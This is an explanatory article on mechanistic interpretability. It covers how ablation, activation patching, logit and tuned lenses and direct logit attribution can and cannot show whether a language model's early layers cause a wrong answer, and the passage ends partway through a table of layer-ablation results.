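# Tracing a Language Model's Errors to Its Early Layers: What Ablation, Patching and Logit Attribution Can Show

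## What it means for an early component to cause an error

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. When the model gives a wrong answer, researchers can look inside it for the part that caused the error. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It relies on three main techniques: decoding intermediate states into words, removing parts of the network, and copying internal states from one run into another.

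Every later computation builds on the early layers, so almost any damage there changes the answer, whether or not the mistake began there. Testing whether an early layer caused an error first requires defining "caused", because the word has at least four senses that call for different experiments.

### From text to logits

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design most language models use, each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Only the attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads, each of which carries information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP block works on one position at a time and contains many simple units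 called neurons.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step from one layer to the next as an addition:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added at that position. To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector at the last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by an output matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

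A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these units along with less obvious ones, such as directions in activation space that don't correspond to any single neuron. Early layers are roughly the first third, or about the first ten or eleven in a 32-layer model.

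To study a particular mistake it helps to have one number for it. The error margin M compares two candidate answers:

M = logit of the wrong answer − logit of the right answer

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney, giving Sydney a logit of 14 and Canberra 12. The margin M is then +2. The model errs when the margin is positive and favours the right answer of the two when it is negative. M measures the mistake better than Sydney's logit alone because raising all logits equally does not change it. The final vector is a sum, so as long as the rescaling factor stays fixed, the margin is also a sum, and each component raises or lowers it by some amount.

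The margin can fall to zero either because Canberra has gained on Sydney or because the model no longer favours any city. This weakness matters a good deal for early layers.

### Four senses of "responsible"

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that we already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, including every weight and activation. But a list of these facts gives a human reader no understanding. The claim that an early component is responsible for an error summarizes the list in one sentence, and other summaries would keep different facts.

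Saying that an early component causes an error may mean that the component is necessary for the error, so the error disappears without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines necessity this way. Researchers test for it by ablation, which means replacing the component's output with zero, an average or some other uninformative value.

A component is sufficient for an error if inserting its state into a run without the error produces the error. The review defines sufficiency strictly, with only the component active, but the test it describes is milder. The researcher runs the model on a reference input that lacks the relevant information, inserts the component's output from a run that has it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. The rest of the network still contributes, so "sufficient" here means sufficient given everything else.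 This standard is easy to meet for large components. For example, copying the entire residual stream, at every token position, from a failing run into a correct one must produce the error, because the later layers receive no other input.

Researchers easily move from one of these claims to the other. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss the case of an experimenter who replaces a component's activations, sees the output change, and claims to have found *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that intervening on the component can change the behaviour, but intervening on another route through the network may work equally well. In a pilot study, they also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them. Readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as asserting more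 than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

Neither test establishes where the mistake entered. A component is the origin of an error if its input is correct but its output is not. The falsehood may already be in the prompt, or an earlier layer may have confused Australia with Austria, in which case a later component that retrieves Vienna is working properly on bad input. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with only observing internal states, where activity at one layer may accurately predict a behaviour while something in an earlier layer causes both.

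Origin is also the most demanding of the four senses, because it requires an account of what the component should have written. That is often easy to give when the component looks up a fact, but it may not be possible yet for an early layer whose output nobody can interpret.

Lastly, specificity is how much more an intervention changes the error under study than it changes other behaviour. If removing layer 1 stops the model from naming Sydney but also stops it from producing grammatical English, the researcher has learned little about the error.

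### A model with two stages

A toy model that can be worked out by hand shows how much these senses can differ. Its early part looks up the capital and the largest city of the country named in the prompt. Its late part gives each of these two entries a weight that depends on the question, and a city's logit is 4 times the total weight of the entries that name it. The late part is faulty. When the question is about capitals, it puts a weight of 0.25 on the capital entry and 0.75 on the largest-city entry, when it should put all the weight on the capital entry.

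For Australia, the early part writes Canberra as the capital and Sydney as the largest city, and both are correct. Canberra gets a logit of 1 and Sydney gets 3, so M = +2 and the model wrongly answers Sydney. For France, the early part writes Paris for both, so Paris gets a logit of 4 and the fault does not show in the answer.

Removing the early part lowers M from +2 to 0 and eliminates the error, so the early part is necessary for it. Copying the early part's output from the Australia run into the France run makes the model answer Sydney, again 2 logits ahead of Canberra, so that output is sufficient to carry the error over. Yet the early part has made no mistake, because the error originates in the late part's weights. A researcher relying on these two positive results would look in the wrong place. The removal was also not specific to the error, since it took away Paris's 4 logits in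 the France run.

A narrower intervention on the same early part gives a different result for specificity. It replaces the largest-city entry for Australia with Canberra and changes nothing else. Canberra now gets 4 and Sydney 0, M falls to −4, and the France run does not change. However, the model now gives a wrong answer whenever someone asks for Australia's largest city. This is a reasonable repair, but it is no evidence that the early part was the source of the error. It also shows that specificity depends on both the component and how it is changed, so the statement "layer 3 is specific to this error" is incomplete unless it also names the intervention.

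If instead the late part is sound and the early part lists Sydney as the capital, so that M = +4, the error originates in the early part. The model could also have a second early part with the same false entry, and a late part that responds fully when either of them supplies it. Removing one early part would then leave M at +4, so neither is necessary. Each is sufficient, though, because inserting it alone into a run whose prompt names no country makes Sydney the answer by the same margin. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) mathematically constructs pairs of runs in which every swap of a single component is sufficient and no removal of a single component is necessary.

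Sufficiency also has limits, because the early part produces the error only when the question is about capitals. Inserting the false entry into a run that asks for a country's currency has no effect, since the late part gives capitals no weight there. The early part is still where the error comes from.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

In the toy model, the early part affects the logits only indirectly, through the late part. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines both kinds of effect in a way that also works for nonlinear systems, and McGrath and colleagues apply the same distinctions to transformers.

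Let c be the component's output in the run under study, and c′ the output that the researcher puts in its place. Let r(c) stand for everything that later components write when the component's output is c, and let M(c, r) be the error margin that the two produce together. Then:

- Total effect = M(c′, r(c′)) − M(c, r(c))
- Direct effect = M(c′, r(c)) − M(c, r(c))
- Indirect effect = M(c, r(c′)) − M(c, r(c))

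To measure the total effect, the researcher changes the component and lets the change run through the whole network. For the direct effect, the researcher changes the component but holds every later component at its original output, so only the change in what the component itself writes to the residual stream can affect the result. For the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the component's own contribution as it was and gives the later components the outputs they would have had after the change. In the toy model with the faulty late part, removing the early part has a total effect on M of −2, a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −2.

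Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems but not in general. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when under treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. If the patient is given the treatment but still takes no aspirin, the patient does not recover, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone is useless, the indirect effect is also zero. The total effect is still positive, because a treated patient normally takes aspirin and recovers.

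This problem does not arise at a transformer's last step, because the outputs of all components add together in the residual stream. If the rescaling factor is held fixed, the direct and indirect effects on the margin sum to the total effect. The problem returns when a researcher tries to divide the indirect effect among later components, because two of them may each have no effect without the other.

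Papers use different names for the same measurement, which can mislead readers. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the change in output after a researcher alters a component and lets the consequences spread, treating the input as the cause and the component as an intermediate step. McGrath and colleagues call this the component's "total effect", which is the more natural name when the question is whether the component itself caused the error.

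An early component can affect the model's output through many later layers. In a 32-layer model, for example, 29 later layers can use what layer 3 writes. The model makes its prediction at the last token, so a component acting on an earlier token, such as the country's name, has no direct effect on that prediction. McGrath and colleagues note that its influence has to pass through at least one attention head.

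They also measured total and direct effects in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays. They measured changes in the logit of the model's top answer rather than in an error margin. Removing early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, whereas in the very late layers only the direct effect was sizeable. A researcher who looks only at direct effects will therefore tend to conclude that the early layers play no part in the model's behaviour, while one who looks only at total effects will find them involved in almost any behaviour, mistaken or not.

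Testing an indirect route link by link does not show that the early component caused the error either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an early component may alter a middle layer, and that layer may alter the error margin, even if the early component makes no difference to the margin. Mueller expects such cases to be normal in neural networks, except where everything has to pass through a single bottleneck.

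### Oxygen and the struck match

Many early components look more like enabling conditions for an error than causes of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) introduces this distinction with the example of a match, which needs oxygen to light, though most people would say that striking it caused the flame. Similarly, a layer that turns raw tokens into something the rest of the network can use does so in correct runs as well as incorrect ones. Removing that layer ends the error in the same way that removing the oxygen keeps the match from lighting.

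Biologists draw a related distinction between permissive causes, which allow a process to happen without specifying how it should go, and instructive causes, which shape the result. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses cases in which the presence of one protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. Such a protein is permissive, because it does not specify how the part should form. Similarly, showing that an early component is necessary for an error does not establish whether the component permits an answer of any kind or determines that the answer is Sydney.

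Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between causes and conditions is real. John Stuart Mill held that people pick "the cause" out of the many conditions capriciously, and David Lewis dismissed the practice as "invidious discrimination". Scientists from a planet without oxygen, for example, might well blame a fire on the oxygen. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, writing about causation in the law, objected that people's choices are far too predictable to be arbitrary, because people single out whatever is abnormal in the circumstances. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a way to reconcile the two positions. On this view, the choice of cause looks capricious while the question is vague, but speakers can be expected to agree once they have settled which alternatives they are considering.

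Some philosophers therefore include the alternatives in the causal claim, in the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam's hunger caused him to eat an apple rather than toss it aside, but did not cause him to eat the apple rather than a pear. Causal claims about language models also need both alternatives specified. The error margin specifies the alternative effect, because it compares Sydney with Canberra rather than with silence or nonsense. The researcher specifies the alternative cause by choosing what to put in the component's place. An ablation uses something uninformative, and a swap uses the component's output from another run.

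Whether an early component counts as a cause of an error can depend on the alternative its output is compared with. In the toy model with the faulty late part, replacing the early part's output with an empty one changes the error margin by 2. Replacing it with the output of a flawless lookup does not change the margin, because the early part's lookup was already flawless.

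## Reading a wrong answer in the model's intermediate states

Before using ablation or swapping, which change what the model computes, researchers often look for the wrong answer in the residual stream, layer by layer, or split the final error margin into the amounts that individual components contributed. These two methods take less compute, because one ordinary run supplies all the vectors they need, but they work much better near the end of a network than near the beginning.

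### Decoding a state before the model has finished

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last step early. It takes the residual stream h after some layer, rescales it as the model would rescale the final vector, and multiplies it by the output matrix W:

logit lens(h) = norm(h) · W

The result is a logit for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer. On the Australia prompt, this gives an error margin at every layer, so a researcher can plot where Sydney's logit rises above Canberra's. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character-counting errors, uses similar curves to find where a model suppresses the right answer.

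The final vector equals h plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens therefore amounts to setting those additions to zero, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out. If the later layers normally add something large, the output matrix receives a vector unlike its usual inputs. The same information may also lie along different directions at different layers, and the output matrix fits only the final layer's directions.

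In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

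Their correction, the tuned lens, adds a small translator for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The vector b approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A converts that layer's directions into the final layer's. Training adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model stays fixed. The resulting predictions are more accurate and much less biased. They also depend on features that affect the model's output. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the directions whose removal most changed the readout also tended to change the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

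This training target can teach the translator to predict the model's final output before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. The logit lens showed both words, but it produced only word fragments in the first 58% of the layers. A researcher trying to find the layer where an error arises should therefore expect the logit lens to show the wrong answer too late and the tuned lens to show it too early.

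### What the lenses find in the first third of the layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these first-layer predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine as context becomes available. When they applied the logit lens to the same models, rare tokens dominated the early layers instead.

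They also checked whether the tuned lens itself was producing the frequent words. On average, it gave each token about the same probability as the model's final layer did, but a lens that ignored the prompt and always returned average word frequencies would pass this check too. They then trained a new version in which the word "the" counted a thousandth as much, and "the" still came up constantly in early layers. This check is stronger, though it covers only one token.

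Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix A did almost nothing in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Removing b made its readout nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage there came from b, which is the same for every prompt. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, weighs each direction by its average effect on the model's later output. It recovered intermediate steps earlier than the other two lenses but was also noisy in the first third, and they judge that none of the three gives meaningful readouts there. Their result may not carry over to Pythia, but an early readout that would look much the same for any prompt cannot explain why a model got a particular prompt wrong.

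The tuned lens does better in the middle of the network. Gupta and colleagues copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but beyond a certain layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted this layer well in three of the four models, but its prediction was too late in the fourth, Llama 3 8B.

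### Splitting the error margin among components

A lens reads the running total. Direct logit attribution splits the final total into its parts. Let x be the final vector at the last position, x₀ the token's starting vector, and c₁ to cₙ the outputs that the components added there:

x = x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Before applying the output matrix, the model divides x by a measure of its size, σ. (Many models also subtract an average and apply learned weights, which researchers can fold into the output matrix.) Let d be the column of the output matrix for the wrong answer minus the column for the right one. Apart from a constant in some models, the error margin is then

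M = d·x / σ = d·x₀/σ + d·c₁/σ + … + d·cₙ/σ

Each term is one component's share. A head with a share of +0.5 has written half a logit towards Sydney and away from Canberra.

This decomposition is exact. But a researcher who reads a share as the amount by which the margin would fall if the component had written nothing is assuming that σ would stay fixed, when it depends on x and would change too. Suppose that d·x is 10 and σ is 5, so that M = +2. A component that writes nothing along d has a share of zero, but if removing it shrinks σ to 4, the margin rises to +2.5. Freezing σ at its original value hides this effect. The omission is tolerable when asking why the model preferred one answer to another, since dividing by a different positive number cannot change which answer is ahead.

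Attribution can badly distort the size of a component's effect, though. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared attributed shares with true direct effects for every attention head of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 stretches of text. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed σ, the discrepancy fell to zero. They measured only the correct token's logit, and an error margin may be distorted less, because any shift common to all logits cancels out. The evidence for late components is more reassuring. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), attribution and direct intervention gave the same pattern for neurons in layer 10 of the same 12-layer model and differed only in magnitude.

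### When a later head erases what an early head wrote

Even a perfectly measured direct effect can point to the wrong component. Suppose an early head contributes +2.0 towards Sydney. A later head reads this output and writes 95% of it back with the opposite sign, contributing −1.9. The rest of the model contributes +0.7.

| Contribution to the error margin | Full model | Early head removed |
|---|---|---|
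| Early head | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later head | −1.9 | 0 |
| Everything else | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Error margin | +0.8 | +0.7 |

The early head has the largest share, two and a half times the whole margin. Yet removing it lowers the margin by only 0.1, and the model still answers Sydney, because the later head then has nothing to cancel. Subtracting the early head's share from the margin would wrongly predict a margin of −1.2 and the answer Canberra. Removing the head has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.9, for a total effect of −0.1. Attribution gets the direct effect right, but a researcher who mistakes it for the total effect blames the wrong head. The later head only cancels the early head's output, though its share of −1.9 makes it look like a safeguard against the error.

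In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a real case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and eight attention heads in each. They followed the output of head 2 in layer 0 through the network on 300 samples of training text. At each later point, they calculated the proportion of the head's output still present as a·b / |b|², where b is that output and a is the residual stream at that point. The proportion stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, but was 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2.

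Six of the eight heads in layer 2 together removed most of the early head's output by writing it back with the opposite sign, at about 91% of its original size. To check that they were responding to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information those six heads copy and left everything else in place. The proportion of the early head's output that survived layer 2 then rose from 0.12 to 0.91.

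The erasure also appeared in attributions of the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, computed on 30 samples. Where the early head had a large share of the difference, the erasing heads tended to have a large share in the opposite direction (correlation −0.70). On average, the erasing heads cancelled 61% of the early head's share. The erasure was less complete than in the worked example, although components after layer 2 seem to remove some of the remainder.

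Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts to exploit the problem. One reads "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Attribution indicates that the early head favours "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text, its attribution share barely changed, so the head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. In the same test, the shares of other heads with large shares changed drastically. The model is tiny, and it answers all four hand-picked prompts correctly. The results prove that attribution can fail in this way, but they don't show how often it does. Janiak and colleagues recommend using varied prompts with different right answers, so that constant pushes average out, and adding activation patching to capture indirect effects.

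Erasure makes an early component look too important, but attribution probably more often makes one look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers act almost entirely through later ones, so most early components will have a share near zero, and those that write only at earlier tokens will have none. In the toy model whose early part lists Sydney as Australia's capital, attribution would assign the entire margin of +4 to the late part, although that part is working properly. Even at the last position, attribution counts only what a component writes along d, the direction that separates Sydney from Canberra in the output vocabulary, and an early component may write along directions that only the next few layers use.

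### A late head that pushes towards the letter Q

Attribution can be very informative about late components. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with O. They patched each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn and found that heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 mattered most. The first number is the layer, counted from 0 to 11. All three heads appear to attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

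They next used gradients to find replacement third words that make the model fail, and collected 1,000 failing prompts. Words beginning with A were about six times as common in these prompts as in the original data, and words beginning with S were about three times as common.

On the failures with A, the shares of all three heads favoured a wrong letter, but head 10.10's share was considerably larger than the other two. García-Carrasco and colleagues then measured how strongly this head promoted each capital letter and found that it consistently promoted Q. The failures with S gave the same result. The method had therefore picked out one head of 144 and identified the wrong letter it was promoting.

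Logit attribution was well suited to head 10.10 because the head writes at the prediction position in the second-to-last layer, so few later components can erase or transform its output. The head also writes a letter, which is already in the output vocabulary. However, the attributions do not establish that the error begins in this head. If an earlier layer encodes the first letter of certain words poorly, a head that copies accurately will still copy the wrong letter.

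### Where the answer appears and where the error began

The lenses have the same limitation. If an early layer confuses Australia with Austria, Vienna becomes readable only after a later layer has looked up the capital, and a researcher watching for Vienna will date the error to the lookup. That can be many layers after the confusion. When Gupta and colleagues followed correct one-token facts with the tuned lens, the answers emerged on average around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, both of which have 32 layers.

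A lens can also show a wrong answer at layers where nothing has gone wrong yet. On sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" on average until the last layer. If the model wrongly calls a hostile review positive, a lens may well show "positive" ranked higher from the middle of the network, but it might show the same for a hostile review that the model goes on to classify correctly. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with matched correct runs.

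The layer at which a model settles on an answer is also only a weak sign that the answer is wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to find this layer. Wrong answers tended to settle later, with 97% of the correlations between error and settling layer being positive. But 80% of the correlations were below 0.3, which is too weak to diagnose a single answer.

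The information a researcher can decode at a layer may not be what the model uses there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a simple classifier could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the classifier could read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but changing them did not affect the answer.

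Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for such a mismatch in factual errors. They planted falsehoods in prompts to Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model with 32 layers. At layer 10, a classifier could separate truth from falsehood with 77% accuracy, but removing the direction it relied on restored no correct answers. Removing the direction for the false token between layers 19 and 29 restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases where the model had repeated the falsehood although the truth was readable in its internal states. Removing a random direction restored none. The first result is weak evidence that the model does not use the information at layer 10, since there is little reason to expect that deleting a marker of truth would make a model more truthful. The second shows that the later layers carry the error. But the falsehood was in the prompt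 from the start, so it can be blocked in layers 19 to 29 but did not originate there.

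## What happens when whole layers are removed

Finding a wrong answer in the residual stream doesn't show whether the model uses it there. Ablating a component can test this, but the later layers still need an input, so the researcher has to replace the component's output with something else. The replacement can do more damage than the loss of the output.

### What goes in the gap

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Skipping a layer is zero ablation of its attention and MLP blocks at every token position, so the residual stream passes through the layer unchanged. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, picked at random. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) add a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses the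 fixed vector that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to the intact model's. They find this vector by gradient descent.

The toy model with the faulty late part shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a researcher replaces the early part's output on the Australia prompt. The prompts used for averaging and fitting are about the capitals of Australia, France and Japan, and the vocabulary contains only Canberra, Sydney, Paris and Tokyo.

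| Replacement | Error margin M | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | +2 | Sydney |
| Zero | 0 | Four-way tie |
| Resample (from the Japan prompt) | 0 | Tokyo |
| Mean | +0.67 | Paris and Tokyo tie |
| Optimal | about +1.8 | Paris and Tokyo tie |

None of the four replacements depends on the prompt the model is answering, yet the margin ranges from 0 to almost its original size. The mean and the optimal vector preserve some of it because Australia is one of the three prompts used to compute them, so both contain a trace of Sydney. In a large and varied set, one prompt would have little effect. But averaging over prompts that all produce the same wrong answer can bring back the error the replacement was supposed to remove. Optimal ablation is especially prone to this because it fits the vector to the intact model's predictions, including the wrong ones. Fitting it to the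 correct answers would create the opposite problem, since the vector could then supply the right answer by itself.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component had computed about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the value that replaces the component's output. That value can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, as when the toy model answers Tokyo. It can also create a combination of signals that never occurred in training, so training has not shaped how the later layers respond to it.

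Replacing a component's output with zeros causes spoofing when later layers depend on its usual output. Suppose, as Belrose and colleagues do, that a component writes a value close to 10 along some direction on every prompt. The value carries no information about the prompt, but later layers can rely on it as a constant. Zeroing it may do great damage and make the component look important, while replacing it with its mean would change almost nothing.

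The mean can be a value that later layers have never received. For example, if a component writes +5 on half of all prompts and −5 on the other half, its mean is 0. A resampled output is always realistic on its own, but it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream, as when one head's output comes from a prompt about Japan and every other head's comes from a prompt about Australia. The optimal vector tends to be the least disruptive, though some components may have no neutral value.

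Li and Janson treat the optimal vector as a baseline because no replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component's output is fixed at a, where loss measures the distance from the intact model's predictions. The optimal vector is the value of a that minimizes g(a). Resampling, for example, picks a at random, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over many values of a, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Any damage that a prompt-independent replacement does beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

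In tests on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. So when a researcher zeroes a typical component on this task, nearly nine-tenths of the damage comes from the zeros. The proportion may differ for other tasks and for whole layers.

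### Skipping one layer

Most studies of whole layers skip them, which replaces each layer's output with zeros, so their results include any spoofing the zeros cause. Even so, most single layers can be removed with little effect. Belrose and colleagues skipped each of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers in turn and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Only the first layer was crucial. Skipping any other layer, including the rest of the first third, barely raised perplexity.

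In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran a larger version of this test on four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. They deleted one layer at a time, or swapped it with its neighbour, and compared each altered model with the intact one on a million tokens of text. When the altered layer was not at either end of the network, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

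Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the models' predictions. They became very uncertain, with probability spread over many tokens rather than concentrated on one favourite. This is the worst kind of damage for a study of errors because it tends to shrink the error margin whatever caused the error. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the current token, without context.

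Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Skipping a layer was catastrophic near the start but not in the middle. They measured how similar the residual stream is from layer to layer, and on that basis counted two "beginning" layers in this model and three in the 40-layer 13B version. In both models, these fragile layers make up much less than the first third of the network.

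A layer may do something distinctive even if the model can work without it. Sun and colleagues also replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the centremost one. This hurt performance far more than skipping those layers, which suggests that the middle layers don't all do the same job. When several middle layers were skipped, scores fell fastest on mathematical word problems and science exam questions, and more slowly on common-sense tests.

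The figure of 72 to 95% also gives a rough base rate for how often deleting a layer removes an error. If wrong answers change about as often as other predictions, deleting an arbitrary middle layer will remove roughly 5 to 28% of them. The true rate is probably higher, since models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. A researcher who deletes layer 12 and sees one mistake disappear has therefore learned very little about its cause. A layer could also be essential for recalling one particular fact even if deleting it barely changes average perplexity over a million tokens.

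### How far the damage spreads

Two deletions that change the output equally can do very different things inside the model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the internal changes in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They skipped one layer and recorded what every later layer then added to the residual stream. For each later layer, the effect was

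size of the change in what the layer adds / size of what it normally adds

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model considerably changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the second half changed this much less, although it affected the model's current prediction about as much. They conclude that layers in the second half do important work largely independently of one another.

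A second experiment skipped a layer only at the tokens up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect only at the tokens after it. Layers in the second half had almost no influence on these later tokens, apart from a few at the very top. Layers in the first half had much more influence, so they appear to produce results that the model reuses at later tokens.

These are worst-case figures from a handful of prompts, because Csordás and colleagues took the largest change across all tokens and problems. They do not contradict the tiny average effects in Pythia, since later layers can change what they add without changing the predicted word. But they do make early ablations harder to interpret. If deleting layer 10 of 80 removes an error, the explanation could lie in any of the 70 layers that follow, many of which now compute something different, whereas deleting layer 70 leaves few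 other changes that could explain it.

### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues base a hypothesis about what happens at each depth on their deletions and other measurements. In the proposed first stage, detokenization, the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. Consistent with this, attention heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do. One head around the second layer of the 32-layer Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece.

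The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model works out properties of the text that may be useful later. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction during this stage, but simple classifiers become much better at extracting information such as places and dates. From about the halfway point, the model turns these properties into candidate next tokens, a stage called prediction ensembling. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common and are most numerous about 85% of the way through the model. In the last few layers, a stage Lad and colleagues call residual sharpening, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

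If the hypothesis is right, it suggests that different mistakes begin in different stages. A model that misreads a rare surname split into four tokens has probably gone wrong in the first stage, and one that has the right answer and then suppresses it has gone wrong in the last. But Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so any particular kind of token may not follow the pattern. Researchers can therefore use the hypothesis to decide where to look for an error, but not to establish where a given error began.

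### Removing a third of the network

A model may be able to do without a single early layer beyond the first few, but not without large groups of them. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested this on Falcon-H1-0.5B. Each of the model's 36 blocks has two parallel paths for moving information between tokens, ordinary attention and a state space model (SSM), which carries a running summary of the text forward. They zeroed one path in the early, middle or late third of the blocks and left the other running.

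| Paths removed | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .568 | .736 | .512 | .400 |
| Early SSM | .255 | .294 | .274 | .020 |
| Middle SSM | .454 | .592 | .457 | .280 |
| Late SSM | .538 | .676 | .485 | .160 |
| Early attention | .278 | .244 | .442 | .040 |
| Middle attention | .441 | .555 | .412 | .000 |
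| Late attention | .553 | .659 | .492 | .260 |

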